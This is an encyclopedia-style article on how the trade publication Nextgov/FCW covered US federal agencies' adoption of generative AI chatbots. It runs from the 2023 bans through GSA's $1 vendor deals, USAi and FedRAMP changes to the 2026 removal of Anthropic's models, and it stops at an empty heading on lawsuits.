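# Nextgov/FCW's coverage of generative AI in US federal agencies

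## The publication, the purchasing rules and the chatbot bans of 2023 and 2024

Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images on request. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released to the public in late 2022, made it familiar. Since then, US federal agencies have been deciding whether their staff may use such tools, on what terms and at what price. Nextgov/FCW, a trade publication about federal government technology, has covered those decisions from the first cautious statements of 2023 to the disputes over suppliers and usage fees in 2026.

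### Nextgov/FCW and its owner

Nextgov/FCW's double name comes from a merger. FCW, originally *Federal Computer Week*, began as a print weekly in 1987, and Nextgov followed in 2008, according to Nextgov/FCW's *About* page. The two competed until 2021, when GovExec, Nextgov's publisher, bought FCW and several sister titles from 1105 Media. Washington Technology, one of the titles sold, reported in *We're part of another GovExec media buy* (2021) that this was GovExec's eighth acquisition since the previous December and that a private equity firm, Growth Catalyst Partners, backed GovExec.

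For two years Nextgov covered emerging technology while FCW covered procurement and policy. In May 2023 Konkel, Mazmanian and Schneider (2023) announced in *Combining FCW and Nextgov* that this split no longer served "our readers or our customers". The readers are officials and contractors who work in or around federal technology, and the customers include companies that pay to reach them. GovExec sells advertising, reprints, events and what its *About* page calls marketing services. In trade publishing, marketing services usually include sponsored articles and events, which readers have to distinguish from the newsroom's work.

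Commercial material can also enter the news through ordinary coverage of vendors' research. In early 2025 Nextgov/FCW listed among its AI stories one about an Amazon Web Services survey, in which 83% of public-sector respondents reported concern about public trust in generative AI, and another about an IBM report on what adoption depends on. Both companies sell technology to agencies.

Nextgov/FCW has a small newsroom, with four staff reporters listed on its *Contact Us* page, and GovExec's publications share articles. For example, Government Executive ran *The Agriculture Department is taking a ‘cautious’ approach to generative AI* (2023), an account of an August 2023 Nextgov/FCW event, and Nextgov/FCW listed it under almost the same headline. A story that appears on two GovExec sites therefore counts as one piece of evidence.

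### How an agency gets a chatbot

An agency that wants a commercial chatbot first needs a contract. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases and runs shared technology services for the rest of the government. Other agencies can buy from its catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, the Multiple Award Schedule, without holding a full competition.

Chatbots also raise security concerns because most run on the supplier's computers, which receive whatever an employee types. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) sets the security review for cloud services that agencies use. The White House's Office of Management and Budget established it in 2011 to give agencies a standard way to select and authorize these services, according to *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which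 audits the executive branch for Congress. Officials at GSA, NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that waiting for FedRAMP authorizations had delayed their purchases of generative AI.

A service that has passed FedRAMP still needs an authority to operate, an agency's formal decision to accept the security risk of running a system. The agency then writes internal rules: who may use the tool, what data they may enter and who checks the output. In April 2025, OMB required agencies to have a policy on acceptable use of generative AI. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to use the name "super intelligence", or SI, for whatever US law defines as AI, so official pages published since then may use that name. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that old rules and contracts are exempt.

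ChatGPT disrupted this order. Anyone with a browser could use it without a contract, a FedRAMP review or an authority to operate, so in 2023 agencies had to start with the last step and write rules for tools they had never bought.

### The blocks

In early May 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told staff by email that it was blocking ChatGPT and similar sites as an "interim decision" while it assessed legal, privacy and cybersecurity concerns. Politico obtained the email, and Federal News Network, a news outlet for federal employees, credited Politico when it quoted the text. On May 18, Senator John Barrasso, the senior Republican on the energy committee, cited the EPA's decision in letters urging the Energy and Interior departments to block the tools immediately (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Barrasso Tells Agencies to Block AI Access*, 2023).

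GSA's chief information officer, David Shive, signed a letter setting an interim policy on June 9. GSA at first declined to publish the letter, but Federal News Network obtained a copy. The policy was to run until June 30, 2024, according to Cooper (2023). It blocked staff from using public generative AI tools on GSA's network or devices unless they filled in a form describing the intended use. GSA would then allow job-related research and non-sensitive uses that drew on public information. Nobody could enter non-public information, including procurement records, personal data and ordinary internal emails. Programmers could enter only public code, and a person had to manually check any code or publishable text the tools produced.

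GSA gave two reasons. Typing federal data into a public chatbot could move it to a platform not authorized to hold it. The supplier might also train its model on that data, and the model could later reproduce it for somebody else. The first risk is more certain, because the supplier receives the data as soon as an employee submits it, whatever the company does next. The Agriculture Department would soon class such disclosure as a prohibited release of protected information. The second risk depends on how the supplier trains its models and on what they memorize. Neither reason applies strongly to a model that runs inside a system the agency has authorized, under a contract that forbids training on its data. GSA left room for such models in the same letter, which required an assessment and an authority to operate for models that GSA deployed itself, plus specific permission to handle personal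 data.

Nextgov/FCW did its own reporting on one department in this period, Agriculture. In July 2023 the department's chief information officer, Gary Washington, told the publication that "we have to be very cautious" about AI. In August, at the Nextgov/FCW event, the chief data officer, Chris Alvares, saw "a lot of potential" in generative AI but did not yet know how a federal agency could use it safely. He wanted government-wide guidance, and a way to monitor what the tools produced and let people override it. He also said that some of the department's data were of poor quality or carried historical biases, a problem that blocking the tools would not fix. His colleague Jim Barham, from the rural development side, was blunter, saying "we're not going to be leaders in AI".

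The interviews give the reasoning of the people in charge, on the record and at some length, which a leaked memo seldom does, but they include less about what the department was doing. FedScoop's *How risky is ChatGPT?*, an early 2024 survey of agency policies by a competing trade site, says that Agriculture had already rated ChatGPT's risk as "high" in March 2023. FedScoop had first reported that assessment, along with OpenAI's objection that a vulnerability the department cited was not relevant. The August story does not mention the assessment.

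On October 16, 2023, Washington signed the ban, and FedScoop obtained the memo through a public records request. USDA (2023) prohibited employees and contractors from using public generative AI tools in their official capacity or on government equipment, even if the security office had not blocked the tools' sites. It paused all existing projects until a new review board could assess them. The board had eight seats, including seats for a lawyer, a cybersecurity specialist and a civil rights representative, and was to meet monthly. Researchers could continue building and testing models under approved scientific plans.

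The USDA memo also forbade staff from using generative AI to translate or interpret when serving applicants and programme participants, because the risk of giving them wrong information was unacceptable. Moving to secure systems resolves the concern about data leaks, but this concern about accuracy remains, since a farmer who reads a mistranslated eligibility rule comes to the same harm whether the model runs on OpenAI's servers or the department's own.

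The memo was a stopgap, to be replaced by a permanent departmental regulation. Two and a half years later, the department's inspector general found that Agriculture had no generative AI policy, as reported in Government Executive's *USDA is using AI, but doesn't have the required controls* (2026). The finding is hard to reconcile with the 2023 memo, unless the inspectors counted only permanent policies or the memo had lapsed. According to USDA OIG (2026), the office of the chief information officer agreed with the finding and all four recommendations.

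President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 discouraged outright bans in favor of limiting access where necessary and writing guidelines for particular uses, but more blocks still came to light. In January 2024 the Energy Department confirmed to FedScoop that it had a temporary block, and Veterans Affairs confirmed that ChatGPT and similar commercial services were not available on its network, according to FedScoop's *More federal agencies join in temporarily blocking or banning ChatGPT*. The Social Security Administration also had a temporary block. Energy's block was the closest to the order's approach. The department made exceptions for business needs, opened a sandbox (a closed environment for testing) and reached agreements with Microsoft and Google for their cloud AI services, while its national laboratories continued researching very large language models.

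The National Archives acted later and gave a firmer warning than GSA. It told staff that it would block commercial ChatGPT on its network and devices from May 6, 2024. *National Archives Bans Employee Use of ChatGPT*, by the technology news site 404 Media, broke the story. The agency's chief information security officer, Keith Day, wrote of an "unacceptable risk" to its data. He cited media reports that personal and corporate information was turning up in ChatGPT and other AI services, as quoted by Federal News Network. GSA had described what could happen, but Day told staff that any sensitive data they entered would become part of the data set and could not be removed. Press reports are thin support for that claim. Although his reasoning applied to other AI services too, the ban covered only ChatGPT, and the agency was exploring Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini, according to Potomac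 Officers Club's *ChatGPT Banned on NARA Systems Due to Data Risks*.

Homeland Security had the same concern but chose to permit the tools with conditions. In a memo of October 24, 2023, eight days after Agriculture's ban, it set rules for commercial generative AI and conditionally approved ChatGPT, Bing Chat, Claude 2 and the image generator DALL-E2, FedScoop reported. Employees needed training and approval, and could use the tools only with public information. This policy differed less from GSA's than the words "ban" and "approval" suggest, since both agencies kept internal data out of public chatbots and granted access on request. But GSA blocked the tools and had employees file a form for an exception, while Homeland Security had them take a training course. *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools* (Boyce, 2024) reports that thousands had taken the course by December 2024.

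### Government-run chatbots

Even trained employees were limited to public information, and most office work involves information that is not public. To address this, Homeland Security launched DHSChat, its own chatbot for internal data, in December 2024 for about 19,000 headquarters staff and for pilot users in ten component agencies. Nextgov/FCW covered the launch in a story that Government Executive also ran, as *DHS launches internal GenAI chatbot to leverage non-public data* (2024). The story relayed the department's announcement, with its figures and a quotation from Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas.

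Homeland Security's approvals of commercial tools did not last. Under a new departmental policy, the department's Coast Guard later told employees to stop using commercial generative AI tools for work immediately and to cancel any subscriptions. Homeland Security had been the most permissive of these agencies, but its policy was now roughly what Agriculture had said in 2023 that it wanted, with staff limited to internal tools. EPA, the first to block chatbots, gave its staff an internal tool in May 2025, according to E&E News' *EPA’s new AI tool disagrees with Zeldin on climate change*. The State Department also built an internal tool, StateChat.

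GSA's version caused the most alarm, largely because of its timing. GSAi began under President Biden in 10x, a small technology team inside the agency, according to Gülen (2025) in *Is AI about to replace thousands of government workers?*. About 150 employees tested it in February 2025. In early March Wired reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting operation that Elon Musk backed, had sped up the project and extended it to some 1,500 workers. Other outlets repeated the report, including Fortune (Nolan, 2025). Engadget reported in *DOGE has reportedly started rolling out a custom chatbot* that users could choose between two of Anthropic's Claude models and one of Meta's Llama models, and that an internal memo suggested using the chatbot to draft emails, write talking points, summarize text and write code.

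GSA was losing staff in the same weeks. NPR's sources put the losses at more than 1,000 people, and the agency had just abolished 18F, a team that helped other agencies build and buy software. Employees feared that the government would use AI to watch them or replace dismissed colleagues. GSA opened the chatbot to all its staff later in March. FedScoop's *GSA debuts new generative AI tool for workers* quotes an official who knew the project as saying that the agency was measuring adoption, "not hours or workers saved". The official also said that employees were not to use the tool to make official decisions, and that GSA had kept the models separate from its internal knowledge bases.

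The timing supports the worry more than the software does, since a chatbot with no access to the agency's records can edit a contracting officer's writing but can hardly do the officer's job. But Wired reported that DOGE eventually wanted the tool to analyse contract and procurement data, which is much closer to the work that GSA's staff do. An official's assurance about how the agency was measuring the tool in March 2025 could not guarantee how later managers would use it.

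How much employees used GSAi is uncertain. GSA found in its own evaluation that 35% of employees had tried the chatbot at least once in the first five weeks. Stephen Ehikian, the agency's acting head, later told a GovExec summit that half of GSA's employees, on average, were using it "every single day", according to FedScoop. Both figures can be true only if use rose very steeply after the launch. The 35% figure is safer to rely on because GSA specified what it measured and over what period. GSA later built on the prototype in USAi, its platform for other agencies.

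The broadest measure of the period is GAO's July 2025 comparison of the AI inventories of 11 agencies. The agencies reported 32 uses of generative AI in 2023 and 282 in 2024, while their total AI uses rose from 571 to 1,110. Generative AI's share of the total therefore rose from about 6% to about 25%. Most of the 282 were still planned or in progress, with 84 only at the stage of a documented need and another 75 in acquisition or development. Three in five were for internal support, such as writing, searching and summarizing.

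GAO picked agencies that had publicly reported generative AI uses in either year, so the ninefold rise does not describe the government as a whole. Agriculture, EPA and the National Archives are not in the sample. A late 2024 Nextgov/FCW headline about "over 1,700 AI use cases" covers a wider set of agencies. An inventory also counts projects rather than users, so a chatbot that serves 19,000 employees may appear as a single entry.

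The breakdown by agency shows that the blocks had little to do with generative AI as a whole. Energy, which blocked its staff from using ChatGPT, listed 16 generative AI uses in 2023 and 26 in 2024, according to GAO. Homeland Security went from 5 to 36, and GSA from none to 2. Energy's total for all kinds of AI fell from 178 to 79 over the same year, mainly because new reporting guidance had clarified what counted as research and development.

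## One-dollar offers, USAi and faster security reviews in 2025

By mid-2025 many agencies had rules for chatbots, and a few had built their own chatbots. In its AI Action Plan, released that July, the White House told agencies to give frontier language models, the most capable on the market, to every employee whose work could benefit from them, according to FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*. GSA spent August trying to make that practical, mostly through OneGov, its programme for negotiating software prices for the whole government as a single customer.

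### The offers

On August 5, GSA announced that it was adding ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to the Multiple Award Schedule, although two of the three were already on it. Carahsoft, a reseller with a schedule contract, had been able to sell ChatGPT through it since June 2024, according to GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), and Claude since July 2025, according to a companion GAO decision. The bigger change came over the next 16 days, when each supplier cut its price to a dollar or less.

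| Product and date | Price per agency | Length | Eligible buyers | Data terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise, August 6 | $1 | One year | Executive branch | No training on inputs or outputs |
| Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government, August 12 | $1 | Up to a year, ending August 10, 2026 | Civilian agencies, Congress and the courts | No training, stated for Claude for Enterprise |
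| Gemini for Government, August 21 | $0.47 | One year | Federal agencies | "Data privacy" features, with no stated promise about training |

OpenAI promised not to train its models on what federal employees typed or on the answers they received. Business customers already had the same protection, according to OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025). The promise addressed GSA's 2023 concern about training on federal data, but resolving its concern about unauthorized platforms still required a security approval.

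GSA's announcement left out the training promise. Government Executive's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year* included it but dated GSA's release to a Monday, although August 6 was a Wednesday. The story also omitted the offer's 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models, which both GSA and OpenAI had published. That term implies that the $1 fee alone covered a service with usage limits.

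Anthropic also charged $1 per agency, although some coverage left this unclear. Washington Technology's *GSA and Anthropic ink deal for Claude AI across all government branches* (2025) reported that Claude would be available to federal employees "for a $1 fee", which a reader could take to mean $1 per employee, or $100,000 for a department with 100,000 employees. But GSA (2025) listed the term as "Access for $1 Per Agency", and the purchase guide, Carahsoft's *GSA OneGov Initiative*, gives a "price per organization".

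The offer in Carahsoft's guide is narrower than the one GSA announced in other ways. GSA had advertised Anthropic's "frontier models", but the guide limits buyers to Haiku and Sonnet, which leaves out Opus, Anthropic's largest line at the time. Because the end date was fixed, an agency that signed up in February 2026 would get about six months. The guide also restricts the executive-branch offer to civilian agencies, so the Defense Department could not use it. Congress and the courts could get the same terms, but they had to approve the arrangement and buy through their own contracts.

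Google charged less and included more. Agencies got the Gemini models, enterprise search, image and video generation, the NotebookLM research tool and ready-made agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence), and employees could build their own agents. The price covered one year, according to *Introducing ‘Gemini for Government’* (Dahut, 2025), while GSA (2025) described the offer as valid through 2026. According to a Carahsoft guide, agencies pay for one year, but the offer closes on September 30, 2026. In late September, Elon Musk's company xAI undercut all three by offering its Grok models at $0.42 per agency. GSA (2025) said this offer had the lowest price and longest duration so far.

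### USAi

A nominal price makes it easy for agencies to pick a chatbot without comparing it to others. USAi, which GSA opened on August 14, let them try several before choosing. It began as a six-month trial, according to GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi*. GSA charged agencies nothing at launch but has since introduced fees.

The platform has three main parts. Employees use a single chat interface, where they can choose among models. Programmers use an application programming interface (API), which lets an agency's own software send text to a model and receive the answer. Managers have a console that shows how their staff are using the service. At launch the models came from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

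GSA officials described the selection process to FedScoop. Before a model joins the platform, GSA tests it for safety, for example by checking whether it produces hate speech. GSA then measures how well the model answers questions, and testers try to make it fail, a practice called red-teaming. Agency administrators can see the evaluations and weigh cost, speed, usability and bias for their own purposes. An agency that likes a model can then buy it through the normal federal marketplace.

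USAi also handles data differently from a commercial subscription. An agency that buys ChatGPT Enterprise sends its text to OpenAI and relies on OpenAI's promise not to train on it. On USAi, the companies that make the models cannot see prompts, answers or uploaded documents, according to GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy*. GSA runs the models on cloud infrastructure that has passed FedRAMP. Each agency controls its logs, which its administrators can read for a limited time before the system deletes them. This arrangement addresses both of GSA's 2023 worries but makes GSA responsible for running the service.

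Nextgov/FCW had seen early demonstrations, which gave its launch story a detail missing from GSA's release. *GSA introduces USAi.Gov to streamline AI adoption across government*, Washington Technology's copy of the story, reports that GSA had considered models from up to six more companies: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Cohere, Mistral AI, Stability AI and xAI. It does not explain why none of them were included at launch. One official told FedScoop that American-made models were the main focus, which may explain the absence of AI21 Labs (Israeli), Cohere (Canadian), Mistral (French) and Stability AI (British), but not that of Amazon or xAI.

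The demonstrations also showed central logging, bias evaluation and help with the AI inventories that agencies must compile. Stan Soloway, a former defense acquisition official, told the publication that it was very hard to find out where the government was using AI, and that it would be "all to the good" if GSA could help. USAi can help only with work that agencies do on the platform, and their inventories must also cover the AI they buy or build elsewhere.

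Much of the rest of the story relayed GSA's statements, and one detail looks wrong. The story linked the platform's guardrails to a "2025 Executive Order on Trustworthy AI" that it said President Trump had issued in June. GSA's launch release cites the AI Action Plan and no such order. The Trump order with the closest title, on trustworthy AI in the federal government, dates from December 2020.

A person familiar with the matter told FedScoop that, as of late the afternoon before the launch, nobody had briefed agencies' chief AI officers, who would have to decide whether to use USAi. GSA was also short of staff. More than 2,100 employees had accepted deferred resignation offers, according to the Nextgov/FCW story, while the agency was taking over more of the government's purchasing and overhauling FedRAMP. A shared platform can help when staff are short, particularly at agencies too small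 to build their own. One small agency told GSA that it could not have had "these kinds of capabilities" otherwise, although GSA chose which comments to publish.

### GSA's approval and the FedRAMP priority route

The $1 offers alone did not let employees put government information into a chatbot. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no FedRAMP authorization of their own in August 2025, according to FedScoop's *The government wants to fast-track security reviews for AI companies*. The companies relied partly on cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon, which had already passed FedRAMP review. This probably explains how GSA could describe Claude for Government as suitable for work at FedRAMP's High level.

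GSA had also approved ChatGPT Enterprise, but only for itself, whereas a FedRAMP review serves every agency. Other agencies can reuse the evidence, and OpenAI told FedScoop that GSA was open to sharing its authorization letter and package, but an official at each agency still has to decide whether to authorize the product. Government Executive reported that GSA had an "authority to use" ChatGPT Enterprise and took this to mean that the product had met security and compliance requirements, which reads too much into one agency's approval. That approval may also have been incomplete, because FedScoop described GSA as still developing an authorization with OpenAI.

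FedRAMP was already changing its review. Under FedRAMP 20x, which GSA announced in March 2025, suppliers demonstrate their security through measurable indicators that software can check, in place of long written descriptions and annual assessments. From August 18, FedRAMP (2025) gave priority to conversational AI services meant for routine use by federal workers. A service had to meet all of these conditions:

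- It must have the controls that large organizations expect: single sign-on, automatic creation of user accounts, permissions that depend on a person's role, and real-time analytics.
- It must keep customers' data separate and protected. Anything a model learns from training on a customer's data must stay in that customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise.
- At least five of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act must want it, or the council of federal chief information officers must recommend it.
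- It must be on sale through the Multiple Award Schedule.
- Its supplier must be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance.

The condition on data is weaker than OpenAI's promise, because it allows a supplier to train on an agency's data as long as the results stay with that agency. The condition on demand favors products that large agencies already know about, which in 2025 meant those from the companies with $1 offers. An unfamiliar supplier could still use 20x but would not get priority.

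GovExec's story on the route was *GSA launches pilot to streamline FedRAMP for AI products* (2025), written for Washington Technology by its editor-in-chief, Nick Wakeman. It mainly relayed GSA's release. It listed the conditions accurately and quoted GSA's deputy head, Stephen Ehikian, who said the process cut authorization time "from months to a few weeks". It did not mention that FedRAMP had already put ChatGPT Enterprise on the priority list, with authorization at the Low level planned for early November.

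That schedule seems to have slipped. The government shut down from October 1 to November 13, and FedRAMP could not meet suppliers then. It had received 26 complete submissions in the first phase of 20x and finished reviewing only 13, according to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*. FedRAMP's marketplace entry lists ChatGPT as certified at the Moderate level "as of" January 9, 2026, but OpenAI (2026) did not announce Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API until April 27. The January date may record an earlier authorization at a lower level, but the entry leaves the original certification date blank.

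Gemini for Government received its 20x authorization at the Low level on January 21, 2026, according to FedRAMP's *Gemini for Government*. Google Cloud tells its government customers that Low covers publicly releasable information of minimal sensitivity, so this authorization alone would have left employees with about the same limits as the 2023 rules. Google could offer more because Gemini for Government also has a High authorization from the older process, as part of Google's wider cloud services, according to Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview*.

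GSA began testing 20x at the Moderate level in September 2025. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, acknowledged FedRAMP's past problems and said the White House budget office backed the overhaul, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025). FedRAMP has since renamed the levels, so Low is now roughly Class B and Moderate is roughly Class C. The full rules replaced the pilot in 2026, and the AI search company Perplexity was the first to earn Class C under them, according to Will's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (2026). The certification made its product available to GSA and to the Agriculture Department, which had banned public chatbots three years earlier. Anthropic had started the process by then but not finished it.

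An authorized product can differ from the commercial one. The version of ChatGPT that passed FedRAMP initially lacked some commercial features, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*. It has since received newer models, including GPT-5.6, whose arrival Nextgov/FCW covered in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026).

It is unclear how many agencies rely on these authorizations. FedRAMP claimed in November 2026 that products from the pilot had seen "wide-scale usage across government", but admitted that it lacked the data to show this, Will reported. Its marketplace lists one agency authorization for ChatGPT and two for Gemini under 20x.

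### The argument over nominal prices

Supporters argued that the offers would get useful tools to employees sooner. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said that agencies should not have to choose "between capability and affordability". A former GSA employee and another person familiar with the matter told FedScoop that the price gave officials a new reason to move through security reviews quickly. An agency that spent eight months on its review would have only four months of $1 access left.

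Josh Gruenbaum, who ran GSA's purchasing arm, told FedScoop that GSA preferred the short terms while agencies learned about the tools and the technology kept changing. Because GSA was centralizing purchases, he said, "we fully expect companies to deliver favorable pricing in the future". After the Google deal, he added that having several suppliers gave agencies flexibility. His argument about pricing depends on agencies being able to switch suppliers, since a large customer gets a good price only if the supplier believes the customer might leave.

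Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force, runs Ask Sage, which sells agencies its own generative AI service and stood to lose business to $1 competitors. On August 15, the company filed protests against the OpenAI and Anthropic deals with GAO, which hears complaints about federal contracts. Chaillan told Washington Technology, in *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025), that these were one-year deals "with no clear understanding of year two, three, four or five". He also argued that they broke rules requiring commercial prices for commercial products and would lock agencies in to their suppliers. Ask Sage soon protested the Google deal on the same basic grounds, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025).

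Chaillan had a commercial interest, but he also had a point about future prices. OpenAI's spokesperson told FedScoop that agencies would have to pay or lose access after a year, and said only that the company expected them to get better prices than commercial customers. Anthropic's spokesperson spoke of balancing "accessibility with affordability". Neither gave a figure. Both companies have since moved to discounts on metered use, according to GSA's price list, *Buy SI*.

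He was also largely right that the dollar covered the chat interface and that agencies would pay regular fees for secure access to the models. Anthropic confirmed part of this when it told FedScoop that agencies needing its API could go through Google's or Amazon's cloud. His security objection was stronger against ChatGPT, which had no FedRAMP authorization, than against Claude for Government. According to GAO, the security complaint in the Anthropic protest concerned export-control rules.

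The danger of lock-in is harder to judge. An employee who uses a chatbot to shorten emails can switch to another in an afternoon, but an office that has built its own agents in Gemini for Government, or connected its records to one company's system, would have to rebuild that work. The risk therefore grows with the kind of use that GSA wanted to encourage, though USAi reduces it somewhat by keeping other models available. In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (2026), Renee Dudley of the investigative outlet ProPublica compared the offers to the "free" upgrades that technology companies gave the Biden administration after cyberattacks in the early 2020s, which she treated as a warning.

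On December 18, 2025, GAO dismissed the protests against the OpenAI and Anthropic deals without deciding whether Chaillan was right. GSA had made both deals by changing the price list in Carahsoft's existing contract, and GAO reviews the award of contracts, not their later administration. It makes an exception when a change goes beyond a contract's original scope, but only a company that could have bid for the contract itself may raise that objection. Ask Sage sold its product through the same Carahsoft contract, so GAO considered it a supplier, not a potential bidder.

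Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025) called these the only serious challenges to OneGov and quoted Chaillan's complaint about "exploitative loopholes". The ruling leaves a gap because, under GAO's reasoning, none of the more than 300 companies that sell through Carahsoft's contract could protest a $1 price given to a competitor on the same list. A rival reseller might be able to protest, but would have less reason to, since it could ask OpenAI or Anthropic for the same deal.

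## The removal of Anthropic's models from agencies in 2026

On February 27, 2026, after a dispute over military use of Anthropic's technology, President Trump ordered all federal agencies, including civilian ones, to stop using it. Agencies that had accepted Anthropic's $1 offer had to replace Claude, which tested how easily they could change suppliers.

### The dispute

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, discussed adding Claude to its own AI platform, GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the *Order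 on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". The company did not think Claude reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, it argued that a promise to obey the law would not be enough, because AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways existing law did not anticipate. Amodei accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and offered to help it move to another supplier.

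Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, recalled Anthropic's leaders saying in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If that is right, a commander could not be sure in advance that the tool would be available for a lawful operation. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He conceded that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business", but objected to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

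The Pentagon may not have opposed every written limit. OpenAI announced a deal with the department on the night of Trump's order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said OpenAI would amend the deal so that its AI would not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The word "intentionally" makes this limit weaker than Anthropic's ban.

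### The directive

On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that threatens national security, which can bar it from defense work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon Trump posted his order on Truth Social, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X. Hegseth also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense.

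Trump told every agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's products, but allowed six months for "Agencies like the Department of War". In *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, O'Brien and Toropin (2026) took this to mean that only the Pentagon had six months. Nextgov/FCW reported that the whole government had six months, and NASA planned on that basis. Many agencies received no formal guidance beyond the posts, according to the law firm McCarter.

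GSA removed Anthropic from USAi and the Multiple Award Schedule the same day. GSA's purchasing chief, Josh Gruenbaum, said the OneGov deal was over, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). These steps ended the trials on USAi and removed the simplest way to buy Claude. But agencies also used Claude through companies such as Palantir and Amazon, and had to find those uses themselves.

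Nextgov/FCW covered the first removals in a story that its sister site Washington Technology also ran, as *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026). The story relayed GSA's statement and a post by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Nextgov/FCW itself obtained confirmations from the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and a comment from a contractors' association. It also found an $18,960 State Department purchase order with Anthropic in a database that, according to an editor's note, its parent company owns.

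The headline was about contracts, but much of the agencies' action by then had been to switch off access. HHS told Nextgov/FCW that it was phasing Claude out. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reports that HHS wrote internally that it had "temporarily disabled" the tool while it waited for guidance, and asked its divisions to look for alternatives without "implementing changes now". That difference later mattered in court.

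### StateChat

Thousands of State Department employees use StateChat, the department's internal chatbot, to summarize, draft and translate. On March 2, Reuters reported on a memo saying that StateChat would use OpenAI's GPT-4.1 "for now". Nextgov/FCW then obtained an internal document showing that the outgoing model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and that employees who had set up customized assistants on Claude had until March 6 to move them to another approved model.

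Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* was confusing about the consequences. It reported that the change had "impacted the data on the internal chatbot", which was now "set back to data available as of May 2024". A reader could conclude that State had lost nearly two years of records. *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic*, the version on its sister site Defense One, explained that the new model's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months before Claude's, but kept a line saying that "less data is available to StateChat users". The May 2024 date came from the document, and an anonymous source gave Claude's date of June 2025.

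A model's training cutoff is the date its training data ends, but the model can still process newer documents. Either model can summarize last week's cable if an employee pastes it in, or any recent document that a chatbot finds by searching. Neither version of the story gives evidence that employees lost access to files.

The cutoff matters when an employee asks a question without supplying a source. GPT-4.1's training data could not have included Trump's win in the November 2024 election or Marco Rubio becoming secretary of state in January 2025, so the model might confidently name Rubio's predecessor as the current secretary. Claude's training data covered both events. The practical difference between the models may not be exactly 13 months, because training data tends to cover the last months before a cutoff less thoroughly.

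The gap also doesn't close over time, because a deployed model doesn't change until someone replaces it. But OpenAI already had newer models than GPT-4.1 in March 2026, so the old cutoff resulted from State's choice of replacement, not just from the loss of Claude.

### The cost of switching

State could change models quickly because it had designed StateChat to work with several. A person who knew the system told FedScoop that the directive vindicated that choice. About 100 Treasury engineers had used Claude to write code, and a spokesman said their move to OpenAI's and Google's tools had "proceeded easily". The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) was still testing Claude and expected the removal to have no effect on its work.

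NASA had a harder task because it listed two chatbots that used Claude, one in a pilot and one in planning, and it was not clear that either had another model ready. An employee at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of HHS, said the decision, if confirmed, would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts", according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model to continue its work under an FDA contract.

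Spokespeople have a reason to describe compliance as easy, and a frustrated employee may exaggerate, but their accounts still fit the 2025 concern about lock-in. The number of affected systems is uncertain. FedScoop reviewed 20 agencies' AI inventories and found mentions of Claude or Anthropic in about half, but Treasury's did not list Claude, even though the department had 100 Claude users.

### Two lawsuits and two answers

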